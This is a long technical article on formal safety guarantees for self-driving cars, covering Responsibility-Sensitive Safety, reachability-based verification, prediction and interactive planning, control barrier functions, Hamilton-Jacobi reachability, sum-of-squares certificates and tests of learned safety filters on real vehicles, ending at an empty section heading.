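The best-known mathematical definition of reasonable driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They argue that no car can be guaranteed never to crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot avoid a crash if the cars around it steer into it.

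The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The following car travels at speed v and the leader at speed u. The leader may brake at up to B. The following car responds within t seconds, may accelerate at up to a before responding, and then brakes at b or harder.

In the worst case, the following car accelerates for the whole response time. It covers vt + ½at², reaches a speed of v + at, and needs another (v + at)²/(2b) to stop. The leader, braking as hard as the model allows, stops in u²/(2B). To avoid a collision, the gap must be larger than

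d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or larger than zero if d is negative.

This formula compares the two cars only after both have stopped, so the proof also has to show that they don't touch before then. The gap grows or stays the same until the following car is the faster of the two. The model assumes that b is smaller than B, so from then on the following car stays faster until it stops, and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

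If two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), the leader may brake at 8 metres per second squared. The following car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brake at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 15 metres before it brakes and 124 metres while braking. The leader covers 56 metres, so the required gap is about 83 metres.

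Whenever the gap falls to d, the car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. A response that starts from a safe gap cannot end in a collision. It ends with either the gap safe again or the car stopped, and a stopped car may set off only when the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat this argument to prove that the car never hits the one in front, however long it drives, provided that the one in front never brakes harder than B or reverses.

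The braking assumptions determine how much road the rule takes up:

| Own braking (m/s²) | Leader's braking (m/s²) | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 42 m | 2,310 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 m | 1,560 |
| 4 | 8 | 83 m | 1,230 |
| 4 | 10 | 94 m | 1,090 |
| 4 | stops instantly | 139 m | 750 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap. A busy freeway lane carries 2,000 cars an hour or more, so human drivers accept much shorter gaps than 83 metres. They would also move into an 83-metre gap, and the self-driving car would have to fall back each time.

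A designer can shorten the gap by assuming that cars ahead brake less hard, but the proof then doesn't cover those that brake harder than assumed. If a car follows at 83 metres and the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the following car hits it at about 16 miles an hour, unless the following car brakes harder than the 4 m/s² used in the formula. It usually could, since 4 m/s² is closer to firm braking than to an emergency stop, but on ice it might not reach even that.

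Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what every driver may expect of the others. Germany's rules for automated driving set one of them, allowing a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, according to a presentation by IEEE (2022), an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. In the example, this assumption requires a gap of 94 metres.

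### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves and leaves out

RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way, pedestrians and places with a limited view. At junctions, a car without priority may enter if the other driver can still stop in time, which is why the left turn was allowed. If all road users obeyed the rules, there would be no collisions. On real streets some people don't, so the model proves only that the car will not cause a crash, with "cause" defined by its own rules.

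This definition can differ a lot from what most people mean by safe. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing where the pedestrian light is red. Under RSS, an approaching car may keep its normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but city officials who want fewer deaths need to know how often such collisions would happen, and the model doesn't include that rate.

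The model's assumptions about pedestrians are also optimistic in residential streets, where pedestrians have priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that cars must be able to stay half a metre away from someone standing still, which allows for a person who starts moving, reacts to the danger within half a second and stops. But a person who hasn't noticed the car will keep walking. In the van example, the car needs 1.9 seconds to stop from 25 miles an hour, and in that time a pedestrian walks almost 3 metres.

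Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that each driving scenario needs its own rule and its own proof, and that the number of scenarios is huge. He still considers the work worthwhile, because a proved rule remains valid for decades and can protect the car in the situations it covers. The rules also refer to true positions and speeds, so perception errors can make a dangerous gap look safe.

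In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) found inconsistencies in the original definitions behind the existing proofs when they rewrote those definitions in a stricter form. None of the nine automatic verification tools they looked at could even express the problem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed that the rules for braking and accelerating along a lane are safe, but its proof does not cover steering. It used an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof while a person guides it.

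IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, uses the same basic idea. It lists the assumptions that developers must consider about other road users in common scenarios, such as following a car or approaching a junction with a blocked view. These assumptions are limits on speed, acceleration, braking, change of direction and response time. Developers do not have to use RSS, and they choose the values of the limits themselves. IEEE (2024) offers guidance on choosing and validating those values.

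Choosing a value is difficult even for a pedestrian's speed. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, people crossing at junctions averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 metres a second, but one study recorded a maximum of 4.6, by a jaywalker, and the highest figure in the review was 12.4, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A car that needs 1.9 seconds to stop would have to allow for anyone within 3 metres of its lane at walking pace, 9 metres at the jaywalker's speed and 24 metres at the highest speed. The standard's scope, published on IEEE's working-group page, excludes errors of perception and prediction and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

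### Checking every legal move

Another approach is to calculate every place that other road users could legally reach and keep the car out of all of them. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version in test drives. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a safety layer that can be added to any planner. The paper defines "legal safety" as the property that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

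The method repeats the following steps as the car drives, as described by Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what the other road users will most likely do.
2. For each of them, the verifier calculates the region that they could occupy at each future moment through any legal movement.
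3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still avoid all these regions.
4. From that point, it plans a fallback path that avoids them and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car follows the new path. If it fails, the car continues on the path that the verifier approved earlier, including its fallback.

The car therefore always has an approved way to reach safety, even if the next check fails or takes too long. It needs this fallback because the regions grow quickly. If the oncoming car in the left-turn example can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then by physical limits alone it could be anywhere on a 5.5-metre stretch after one second and a 43-metre stretch after three. Counting only legal movements shortens the three-second stretch to 30 metres, because the oncoming car is already at the speed limit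 and cannot legally accelerate. A planner that had to avoid such regions for the whole trip would hardly ever move. With a verified fallback, it can set off and postpone the decision.

In the left-turn example, the verifier would approve the turn, since the other car cannot legally arrive in less than 5 seconds. A driver who accelerates past the limit arrives after 3.6 seconds and hits the turning car. Pek and Althoff's prediction can adapt to people who break the rules, but the turning car may already be in the lane by the time the violation becomes visible.

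Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical urban situations they had recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored all other traffic. According to Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?*, they replayed the recordings to the algorithm, and the guarantee holds only if human drivers drive legally. The replayed drivers also couldn't react to the car. The test is good evidence that the verifier rejects bad plans, but little evidence of what happens when people break the rules or respond unexpectedly. Pek and Althoff also tested a version on a real BMW, in some cases with random steering and acceleration commands as the proposed path.

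They criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, because people may not. They assume instead that people follow a traffic code, which is easier to check, but people break that code every day. They also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, the car has no region to avoid for that pedestrian.

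The calculation grows with the number of people around the car. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with rough regions that are certainly too large and refine them while time remains. If time runs out, the car is more cautious than necessary but still safe under the model.

### Predicting paths from data

Human drivers rarely plan for everything that others could legally do. They expect an oncoming car to keep roughly its current course and speed, because almost all cars do. Learned trajectory prediction gives a planner similar expectations. A network trained on recorded traffic takes a map and the recent movements of each road user, and predicts one or more likely paths for each user over the next few seconds, often with a probability for each path.

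Developers usually score prediction networks by the average distance between the predicted and the actual path. Suppose that 999 oncoming drivers in 1,000 hold their speed and one accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. A network that always predicts a steady speed, and is otherwise wrong by half a metre, misplaces the accelerating car by 8 metres on average over 4 seconds, and by 24 metres at the end. Its average error over all drivers is still only 0.51 metres. A second network that recognises the accelerating driver, but is wrong by 0.55 metres in every case, gets a worse score, although only its prediction would let the self-driving car avoid a crash with that driver.

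A network that must give a single answer can also predict something nobody would do. If half of the approaching cars turn off and half go straight on, the path with the smallest average squared error runs between the two routes and may lead over the pavement. Many benchmarks therefore let the network offer six paths and score only the one closest to the path the car took. This rewards varied guesses, but the score is the same whether the network gave the correct path a probability of 60 percent or 0.1 percent, although a planner would treat the two cases very differently.

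Prediction from data also has a weaker theoretical basis than one would expect from the scores. Hu, Chang and Wang note in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) that driving data are often incomplete and not independent draws from one distribution, so the usual statistical arguments about how a network will perform on new cases don't apply.

When several futures are plausible, the planner should use contingency planning, which prepares for more than the most likely one. In the left turn, the car could roll towards the edge of the oncoming lane for one second, slowly enough to stop before it. By then, the other driver's speed may show whether it is better to complete the turn or to stop. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* as a tree with a shared trunk and one branch for each possible outcome. The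 trunk must keep all the branches open because it isn't yet clear which one the car will need. A purely reactive planner, by contrast, starts its fallback only after it has detected what the other driver is doing.

The tree quickly becomes too large. With six road users and three possible behaviours each, there are 729 combinations. If each road user chooses at five points in time, there are about 200 trillion. Zheng and colleagues call the exact problem intractable, so practical planners keep only a few branches, and the guarantee covers only those. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that a planner might treat another driver's intention as settled once its estimated probability exceeds, for example, 95 percent. Even if the estimates were accurate, up to 1 in 20 of these drivers would do something else.

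### When others react to the car

Most prediction networks estimate what people will do without accounting for what the car is about to do. This is a mistake whenever people respond to the car. A driver who sees the car edging into the junction may brake to let it through, accelerate to get past first, or flash the headlights and wait.

In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what happens when a planner ignores such responses in a crowd. It predicts a region where each person might be, and these regions grow and merge until they cover every way forward. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, which is known as the freezing robot problem. More accurate predictions of each person separately would not solve it, because in a dense enough crowd there is no free path until somebody makes room, and people normally do. In 488 later runs among real crowds, a planner without a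 model of this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner with such a model. A car at a busy crosswalk has the same difficulty, but the consequences of wrongly expecting someone to make room are much worse.

Developers can give the network the car's planned action as an extra input, but the network can then learn the wrong cause and effect from recorded driving. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded encounters, 100 oncoming drivers slowed down of their own accord, and the waiting driver turned in 90 of these. In the other 900, the waiting driver turned only 10 times. At least 90 percent of turns therefore coincide with an oncoming car slowing down, so the network may learn that turning makes others slow down. If the planner relies on this and turns regardless of what oncoming drivers are doing, only 10 percent of them would have slowed anyway, and the rest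 have to notice the car and react.

Game theory models the reaction directly. Each driver has preferences, for instance to make progress and avoid a crash, and chooses the best action given what the other does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither driver would change alone. The left turn has two obvious equilibria: the car turns and the oncoming driver brakes, or the car waits and the driver continues. Both are reasonable, and the theory doesn't determine which will happen. If the car turns expecting the driver to brake, and the driver continues expecting the car to wait, they collide.

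Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in 2016 by letting the car move first. Their planner chooses the car's action by assuming that the human driver will respond in the way that best satisfies preferences learned from human driving. In a driving simulator, the car did things nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to encourage the other driver to go. The assumption is wrong when the other driver hasn't seen the car and therefore doesn't respond to it. Relying more heavily on others to give way lets the car gain more by pushing in, but makes the result worse when someone doesn't give way.

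Solving these games exactly is also hard. If each driver picks one of ten actions at each of eight steps, each driver has 100 million possible plans. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is hard in general, even for two players. A method that was fast for every game would also quickly solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Practical planners therefore search near a starting guess and may find one equilibrium while the human driver is following another.

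### Hidden intentions and the limits of exact planning

A car can also learn about other people by watching how they respond. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which some of the state, such as another driver's intention, is hidden. The planner assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and updates it after every observation.

Suppose the planner gives a 30 percent chance that the oncoming driver will yield. It edges forward and watches for a second. A driver who intends to yield slows down visibly in that time with a probability of 80 percent, and one who doesn't with a probability of 10 percent. If the other car slows, the chance that its driver will yield rises to

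(0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77 percent

Calculations with the model can show that edging forward is worthwhile just for the information it provides. They also show that 77 percent is not enough to justify turning, so the car should keep observing.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in such a model is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, such as verifying a neural network, and most computer scientists believe they are harder. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. A car plans only a few seconds ahead, so the 1987 result is more relevant. Like the result for neural networks, it concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out good approximations.

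Most approximate planners sample possible futures and choose the action with the best average result. With 500 samples, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 encounters is missing from the sample 61 percent of the time, and the planner then calculates as if it could not happen. Developers can sample dangerous behaviour more often and correct for the oversampling, as in simulation, but only for dangers they have thought of. Published guarantees for such planners usually concern how close the average result comes to the best possible one under the model. They don't limit the probability of a crash on a street where people behave differently from the model.

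### Conformal planning when the car changes the data

In 2023 Lars Lindemann and colleagues showed how to plan with conformal prediction, which seems to avoid the need for an accurate model of people. Developers use recorded encounters to calibrate a margin q, then make the planner stay at least q away from every predicted position. The method's guarantee requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and it isn't if people react differently to the new planner.

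Suppose developers collect their data with a car that always waits until the lane is empty. Oncoming drivers pass at a steady speed, the predictions are good, and the margin q is 2 metres. The developers then install a planner that uses this margin to start rolling early and slip in just behind each passing car. An oncoming driver is frightened by this and brakes at 4 metres per second squared for two seconds. That driver's car is now 8 metres behind its predicted position, in the space the planner expected to be empty. The margin was too small because it was calibrated, without statistical error, on how people drive around a car that waits.

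Developers could record encounters with the new planner and recalculate q, but a different margin changes the planner's behaviour, which changes people's reactions again. The first recordings also have to come from a car without a valid guarantee. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, each round of recording would take about 10 million encounters.

A repair from 2025, by Omid Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, limits how much the guarantee can change from one round to the next. It assumes a known bound L on how far other people's paths shift for each unit of change in the car's plan. After a change of size c, the new margin is

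q + Lc

If q is 2 metres, the new plan differs from the old by up to 3 metres, and people shift by at most 0.4 metres per metre of change, the margin becomes 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 metres. The developers then collect data under the new plan and repeat the procedure. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that this keeps the guarantee valid from round to round, and that the plans converge if people's reactions are weak enough. They demonstrated the procedure with a simulated car and pedestrian.

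This is the right problem to solve, but L is hard to justify for real people. A small change in the car's path, such as its front wheel crossing the edge of the lane, can make another driver brake as hard as possible instead of continuing. No moderate value of L is correct for such a driver, and a value large enough to cover everybody would make the margin so wide that the car would freeze again.

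The adaptive method that Huriot and colleagues used does not require exchangeability or a bound on reactions, but all its failures could occur during left turns. Grouping encounters by manoeuvre would help, but the margin would still widen only after the car had failed in some turns.

Engineers therefore lack a bound on how people respond to a car's manoeuvres that holds for the few who respond badly and for new software that has not yet been driven around people. Without one, a planner has to assume that people obey the law, use common sense or behave like the average, and each assumption is wrong for some of the people the car meets.

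## Keeping the car's motion within safe limits

A car's motion is far easier to predict than a pedestrian's, because it depends mainly on the steering angle, the brake pressure and the grip of the tyres. Control engineers can prove that a car will keep away from a given danger if the software has located the danger correctly and the road is no more slippery than they assumed. Most of these proofs rely on finding a set of states that the car never has to leave.

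### Staying where the brakes are still enough

A set of states is invariant if, from every state in it, at least one possible command keeps the car in the set. The states in which a car isn't touching anything do not form an invariant set. A car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres a second hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between meeting a safety limit now and being able to meet it at all future times.

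Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the lane d metres ahead. The car is travelling at speed v and can brake at b, so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Its margin is

h = d − v²/(2b)

and the states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant set. Under full braking, the distance to the truck and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so h stays the same and the car stops h metres short of the truck. At 50 metres, 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour) and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 33 metres and the margin is about 17.

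Suppose the perception system reports that the truck is 50 metres away when it is only 30 metres away. The true margin is about −3 metres, so the car hits the truck even if it brakes fully at once. If it brakes only when the reported margin reaches zero, as the proof permits, and the error stays at 20 metres, it hits the truck at about 35 miles an hour. The proof is correct, but it applies to the true distance, and the car used the reported one.

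### Changing a command as little as possible

A car that did nothing until h reached zero and then braked fully would be safe on paper, but unpleasant to ride in and intolerant of small errors. A control barrier function makes it slow down earlier. This is a function h of the state such that, everywhere in the set h ≥ 0, some possible command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Even if it always shrinks as fast as the inequality permits, it follows the curve h₀e^(−γt), where h₀ is the margin at the start, and this curve never reaches zero.

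For the truck, let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The margin changes at the rate −v − vu/b, so the inequality becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With γ at 1 per second, the limit at 50 metres is −1 metre per second squared. Suppose the planner hasn't reacted to the truck and asks for an acceleration of +1. A safety filter, a module between the planner and the controls, then solves a small optimisation problem:

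minimise (u − u_planner)² subject to u ≤ −1

The filter limits acceleration to −1, so the car brakes gently. If the planner's command had been −2, the filter would not have changed it. The limit would be −3.5 with γ at 0.5 and +4 with γ at 2, and the higher limit would leave the planner's command unchanged. As long as h isn't negative, the limit never falls below −b, so the brakes can always meet it.

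A real filter adjusts steering as well as braking. If both commands enter the equations of motion linearly, as in common vehicle models, choosing the adjustment is a quadratic program, which an onboard computer can solve in milliseconds. The filter also works with any planner, including an unverified neural network. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) added one to an undertrained driving policy that had hit the road boundaries an average of 7 to 29 times, depending on which of four traffic scenarios it was driving in. With the filter there were no collisions, although the filter only had to avoid road edges whose positions it knew.

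All of this requires h to be a valid control barrier function, as *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) emphasises. The distance to the truck, for example, doesn't qualify, because it shrinks at the rate v, which braking can't change instantly. At 15 metres, with γ at 1, the inequality allows at most 15 metres a second, and a car travelling at 20 can't slow to that speed instantly. Accounting for the stopping distance solves this problem for a car driving straight at a truck. No formula that simple exists for a car that brakes and steers at the same time at the limit of its tyres' grip, so engineers have to compute the function.

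*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows how to turn an existing invariant set for a linear system into a safety filter with one tuning parameter. A car's motion is roughly linear in gentle driving but not in a skid.

### Working backwards from the crash

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set for a given model of the car. Let ℓ(x) be the current margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have over the next T seconds, starting from x, if it chooses its best commands and the disturbances, such as gusts and bumps, are the worst possible. Wherever V is zero or less, the worst disturbances can force a crash. For the stopped truck, with no disturbances and enough time to stop, V equals the margin h.

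The classical method computes V on a grid:

1. Cover the range of possible states with grid points, and set V equal to ℓ at each one.
2. Go back by one short time step. For each point and each possible command, find the worst state that the disturbances could lead to, and look up its value.
3. Take the command with the highest of these values.
4. Set the new V to that value or to ℓ, whichever is smaller.
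5. Repeat until the steps add up to T seconds.

The car can then look up V while driving, so nearly all the computation happens beforehand. But with 100 grid points per dimension, a three-dimensional grid has a million points and a six-dimensional one has a trillion. A model of a car near the limit of its grip typically has eight variables, including its position across the lane, its yaw rate and how far it is sliding sideways. A grid over all eight needs 10¹⁶ points, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Every other road user adds about four more variables for position, speed and direction.

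### Learned value functions and their errors

In 2021 Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network. The true value function satisfies a differential equation, the continuous version of the grid calculation. DeepReach trains the network at sampled states and times to reduce the residual, the amount by which the network's output violates this equation.

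*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that a positive residual pushes the learned value above the true one, which can make an unsafe state look safe, while a negative residual only makes the car too cautious. DeepReach penalises both equally, but ConDR trains the network to keep the residual at −ε, slightly on the safe side. Givens and colleagues prove that a perfect solution to this shifted problem never classifies an unsafe state as safe, and that its value is at most ετ too low, where τ is the time remaining. If ε is 0.1 metres per second and τ is 3 seconds, the extra caution is at most 30 centimetres.

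A real network doesn't solve the shifted problem perfectly, so engineers need a correction after training. If the residual is at most δ everywhere, they can treat every state with a learned value of δT or less as unsafe, and this larger set is certain to contain all the truly unsafe states. With δ at 0.5 metres per second and T at 3 seconds, the car must keep an extra 1.5 metres of margin.

Engineers can check the residual at a million states and still miss a small region where it is large, so a finite sample gives only a probabilistic bound. In simulations of aircraft, several vehicles and a quadrotor, with 3 to 13 state variables, ConDR misclassified fewer unsafe states and had fewer collisions than the two methods Givens and colleagues compared it with. These results are good evidence for the training method, but they don't certify any particular network.

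Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove the bound for every state. A solver searches the whole range of states and times for a point where the residual exceeds the limit. If it finds one, they train the network further around that point and run the solver again. Once the solver proves no such point exists, the learned value is within a known distance of the true one. Their case study has two variables, position and speed, like the truck example. No algorithm can settle every problem of this kind, and the search takes a lot of computation.

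Another way to close the gaps between samples is to bound how quickly the function can change. If it can change by at most 0.1 between neighbouring points and passes the check at every point by more than 0.1, it also passes everywhere in between. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the main ways to get guarantees from data. But if each dimension needs 100 points, six dimensions again require a trillion.

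Huriot and colleagues' adaptive conformal method corrects the learned value during the drive. At each step, their filter compares the value it predicted with the value it calculates from the next observation, and after large errors it hands control to a learned backup policy sooner. But both values come from the same network, so the filter can't correct an error that affects both equally. The backup policy is only the safest one the network has learned, and nobody has proved that it is safe.

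### Sum-of-squares certificates

A different approach is to write h as a polynomial and prove the barrier inequality for all states with algebra. The proof then comes down to showing that some polynomial is never negative. This is hard to check directly when there are many variables, but easy if the polynomial is a sum of squares, since a square can't be negative. Quanta Magazine's *A Classical Math Problem Gets Pulled Into the Modern World* gives the example

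5x² + 16x + 13 = (x + 2)² + (2x + 3)²

To find such sums by computer, engineers list the basic terms, here 1 and x, and arrange the polynomial's coefficients in a symmetric table:

| | 1 | x |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 13 | 8 |
| **x** | 8 | 5 |

The polynomial is a sum of squares if its coefficients fit into a positive semidefinite matrix, a property that computers can test. Around 2000, several researchers found that semidefinite programming, a standard type of optimisation, can search for such a matrix.

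The search slows quickly as the number of variables grows. In 2018 Quanta Magazine put the practical limit at about a dozen variables with powers no higher than about 6. A polynomial of that size has a table of 455 rows, with about 104,000 different entries. A walking robot can need 50 variables, which increases the table to 23,426 rows and 274 million different entries.

Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, make the search faster by accepting only tables that are easier to check. In the simpler version, DSOS, each number on the diagonal must be at least as large as the sum of the sizes of the other numbers in its row. This turns the search into a linear program, which computers solve much faster. However, DSOS misses some valid certificates, including the example above, which fails in the second row because 5 is less than 8. The other version, SDSOS, takes somewhat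 more computing but accepts the example. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) confirms that every certificate either version finds is a true sum of squares, so both are rigorous even though they miss some solutions.

These relaxations made much larger problems feasible. In 2014 Majumdar, Ahmadi and Russ Tedrake used them to design a balancing controller for a model of a humanoid robot with 30 state variables. Quanta Magazine reported the work as a possible "100-percent-provable guarantee" against collisions for self-driving cars. Its example is a car in a parking lot that is empty except for a guard booth. The polynomial is negative at the car and positive at the booth, and the points where it is zero form a wall that the car must not cross. On a street, the car would need new polynomials every time an obstacle appeared or moved. Ahmadi and Majumdar's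 method speeds up that calculation, but the wall will still be in the wrong place if the car's perception system misplaces the booth.

Tyre forces are not polynomials either, so engineers have to approximate them and add the error to the margin. If the search finds no certificate, that doesn't prove the car is unsafe, as Samari and colleagues point out, because it may be safe for reasons that a polynomial of the chosen degree can't express. Research on larger systems has since moved towards neural networks, partly because even the faster relaxations grow with the number of variables.

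### Planning a way out at every step

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. Like the fallback paths of Pek and colleagues, it relies on a backup plan that ends in a small set of states engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still at the side of the road. If a command has no such plan, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that has one.

The plan must be long enough to reach one of those states. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop from 12 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, a two-second plan is too short for it to stop, so the filter would reject every command, even on an empty road.

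| Method | Work before driving | Work at each step | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Compute a value for every state, at a cost that grows exponentially with dimension | Look up the value | The largest the model allows, apart from grid error |
| Control barrier function | Find one valid function, which is hard for complicated motion | Solve a small problem for one command | Usually smaller than the largest |
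| Predictive safety filter | Find a small set of safe end states | Plan a whole sequence of commands | Depends on the length of the plan |

The choice between a predictive filter and a learned value function depends largely on how much time the car has to compute at each step. For realistic car motion, the filter's planning problem is nonconvex, so a solver may get stuck and miss a plan that exists, in which case the car can continue with the old plan. A learned value function gives an answer in a fixed, short time, but it may be wrong. For a city street at moderate speed, a predictive filter seems the better basis for a safety argument, because anyone can check its plan against the model, whereas using a learned value means trusting the network unless someone has verified it.

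### Allowing for errors in position, speed and grip

Robust versions of all three methods assume that the inputs are wrong by up to a stated amount and plan for the worst case. For the truck, suppose the distance may be wrong by 3 metres and the speed by half a metre per second, the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds, and the road may allow only 4 metres per second squared. The car then needs

3 + 20.5 × 0.3 + 20.5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 62 metres

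instead of 33. It would have to brake before it came within 50 metres, even if the truck were exactly where perception reported it. Most of the extra distance comes from the uncertainty about grip. Larger allowances also make the car slower and more likely to brake for no visible reason, so engineers have a strong incentive to choose tight bounds.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of what happens when the bound on grip is wrong. The paper's learned safety filter takes the friction coefficient, a measure of grip, as an input. When the coefficient was correct, the car stayed on the track in every trial, at values from 0.4 to 2.0. An error of about 0.10 did no harm. When the true value was 0.92, the car left the track in 40 to 43 percent of trials with an error of 0.20, and in about 90 percent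 with an error of 0.30.

Overestimating grip is more dangerous when the road is already slippery. At a true friction coefficient of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73 percent of trials, and assuming 0.52 led to violations in 17 percent. The difference between 0.72 and 0.92 adds only about 6 metres to the stopping distance from 20 metres a second, so a modest error can cause a filter to fail even if it works with the correct value. Assuming too little grip can also be unsafe, because the filter then gives commands suited to a car with less grip. Each condition had only 30 trials, and even a result of no violations in 30 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10 percent.

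One version of the filter uses the worst value within 10 percent of the assumed friction. It also had no violations, and it was only about 3 percent slower on tracks that weren't in the training data. This version allows for errors of up to 10 percent in the assumed friction, but the change from dry asphalt to ice is far larger.

Engineers can also estimate the bounds from data. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) does this for the acceleration of the car ahead. Its simulation allows a 20 percent chance of leaving the safe set within ten time steps, at 85 percent confidence. These levels are enough to demonstrate the method but far from adequate for real traffic. The simulation also draws the lead car's acceleration independently at each step, but a driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking.

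### Tests on real vehicles

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a learned safety filter on a full-size car at the Toyota Research Institute. A driver tried to race around an oval track whose edges were 3 metres either side of the centreline. The filter slowed the car from 13.5 metres a second (30 miles an hour) on the straights to 9.7 (22 miles an hour) before the turns, and the car stayed on the track. In one turn the driver steered too little, and when the same inputs were simulated without the filter, the car left the track. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

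The filter's network has eight state variables. Dallas and colleagues trained it mainly on trajectories that barely stay on the track, because random samples rarely include them. In simulation, this reduced a small network's failure rate from 66 to 30 percent after a short training run. Longer training lowered the rate to about 8 percent, which is still high for a module meant to prevent accidents.

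In October 2026 Sahin and colleagues reported harder tests, also with eight state variables. A professional driver tried to force the car out of a corridor 3.4 metres wide on each side. The car reached speeds of up to 20.8 metres a second (47 miles an hour) and accelerations of up to about 0.99 g, close to the limit on dry asphalt. The filter compared 129 possible commands at each step and changed the driver's command 84 percent of the time. The car stayed inside the corridor in every session, even when the assumed friction was wrong by up to 0.12. An automatic racing controller then drove the same car with three versions of the filter, including one trained only on other tracks, and lap times differed by only 3.1 percent.

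This is the strongest evidence so far that a learned filter can control a real car at its physical limits. But Sahin and colleagues call their filter uncertified because they have not proved that its errors are bounded. The car counted as "inside" if its centre of gravity was, so its wheels could have crossed the line. Every session was on dry pavement, on one of two simple courses, with no other traffic. In both studies, precise satellite positioning located the car and the software knew the track edges in advance, so neither test included the kind of perception error that makes the car hit the truck.

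The method also works in the air. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes numerous flights in which a filter based on control barrier functions enforced limits on a modified F-16 fighter jet's g-force, altitude and flight area. Avoiding other aircraft remains future work.

Learned filters have so far done worse when other vehicles are involved. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a filter for small-scale racing cars kept 98.0 percent of 1,000 simulated races safe, and the car overtook almost ten times per race. A filter trained only to avoid collisions was about as safe, at 98.2 percent, but the car overtook only once per race. One unsafe race in 50 is respectable for racing research, but a road car needs a failure rate many orders of magnitude lower.

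### Where the proofs stop

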